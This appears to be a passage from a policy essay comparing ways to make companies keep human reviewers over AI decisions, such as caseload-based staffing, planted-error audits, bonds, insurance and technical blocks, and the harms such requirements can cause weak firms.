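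A single yearly figure is easy to manipulate. US nursing homes must submit payroll records showing how many staff worked each day. Using these records, Fangli Geng and colleagues found in 2019 that staffing rose around the annual inspection and dropped afterwards. A count taken only on inspection day would have hidden this pattern.

The rate at which reviewers override the AI is harder to interpret, since a low rate can mean that the AI is good or that the review is careless. If regulators treated a high rate as good, a company could raise its rate by telling staff to change a few harmless decisions each day. Publishing the share of planted errors that reviewers caught would be more informative, if someone outside the company planted them.

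Reporting costs little because companies already keep payroll records and case logs. But it has no penalty of its own and works only if customers, regulators or lenders respond. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer reporting to liability at this stage because reports could give insurers and governments the data they lack. They support California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to report their risks and safeguards and limits the penalties for major incidents to $1 million. That law covers developers, so it would not reveal how many people check an insurer's decisions.

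### Which tests each design passes

| Design | Can outsiders count it? | Does a penalty come before an accident? | Is the money protected? | Does anyone watch a weak firm more closely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing tied to caseload | Yes, from payroll and case logs | Yes, if inspectors fine missing staff | No | No |
| Extra inspection of weak firms | Partly, since some signs need judgement | Yes, if inspectors can restrict the AI | No | Yes |
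| Bond or deposit | Yes | Yes, if the AI cannot run without it | Yes, but usually for victims | Only if someone reviews the amount |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes for the policy, less so for the safeguards | Yes, through a higher premium | Yes, but for victims | Possibly, when the policy comes up for renewal |
| Technical block | Yes, with test cases | Yes, because work stops | No, but cutting reviewers reduces income | No |
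| Published reviewer numbers | Yes | Only through other people's reactions | No | Only if regulators use the figures |

No design passes every test, but some make up for others' weaknesses. Staffing tied to caseload and a technical block both reveal when reviewers are missing, and a small trust fund could pay the reviewers while a regulator steps in. Combining all five designs would be excessive for most uses of AI. For example, a company that automates the sorting of customer emails has little need for a bond.

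### When a requirement does damage of its own

A rule that costs money can bankrupt a company that would otherwise have recovered. The people GAO interviewed about coal worried that making a weak company replace its self-bond could leave it less able to restore the land. If a company loses $5 for every dollar it is short, having to pay $2 million for reviewers could cause it to lose $10 million. The customers and lenders of a basically sound company would have been better off if the regulator had waited.

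Some closures are worth accepting. The invented company's reviewers prevent losses worth twice their wages, so a company that can survive only without them survives at other people's expense. In Texas, the small drillers that left included those with the worst environmental records, and larger firms took over most of their production. Boomhower found that some high-cost production also disappeared, which was probably a gain because its harm may have exceeded its value. Losing an AI company's service might not be a gain if the service was useful and no other company offered one in its area.

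If the required number of reviewers depends on caseload, a financially weak company can also comply by letting the AI decide fewer cases. A company that can afford two reviewers instead of four could halve its automated work, or use the AI only where mistakes are easy to correct. It would lose income, but customers would keep the same protection. A regulator could also postpone a bond payment for a few months if the company accepts such a limit. This is safer than Wyoming's decision to let a company keep operating at full scale without a valid guarantee.

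Extra scrutiny may frighten the lenders a weak company depends on. If a bank learns that inspectors have listed a borrower as distressed, it may refuse to renew a loan, so the listing itself could help cause the distress. US bank regulators keep their ratings of individual banks confidential for similar reasons. An AI regulator could publish how many reviewers each company has but keep its own financial scores private. It could also visit companies for several reasons. FAA inspectors use the same guidance for airlines that are growing, shrinking or in dispute with their workers, so a visit doesn't necessarily mean that an airline is short of money.

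Finally, a staffing rule can keep people in jobs where the AI does better alone. The experiments on joint work suggest this is a real danger, and a fixed ratio would be hard to remove once unions, lawyers and software suppliers had adapted to it. The law could let a company apply for an exemption by showing, with planted errors and an outside tester, that its reviewers do not reduce serious harm. An exempt company would still have to pay for regular audits, since the AI or the cases it handles may change. The regulator should judge the application on the test results alone, because companies that can no longer pay their reviewers will be among the keenest to get an exemption.
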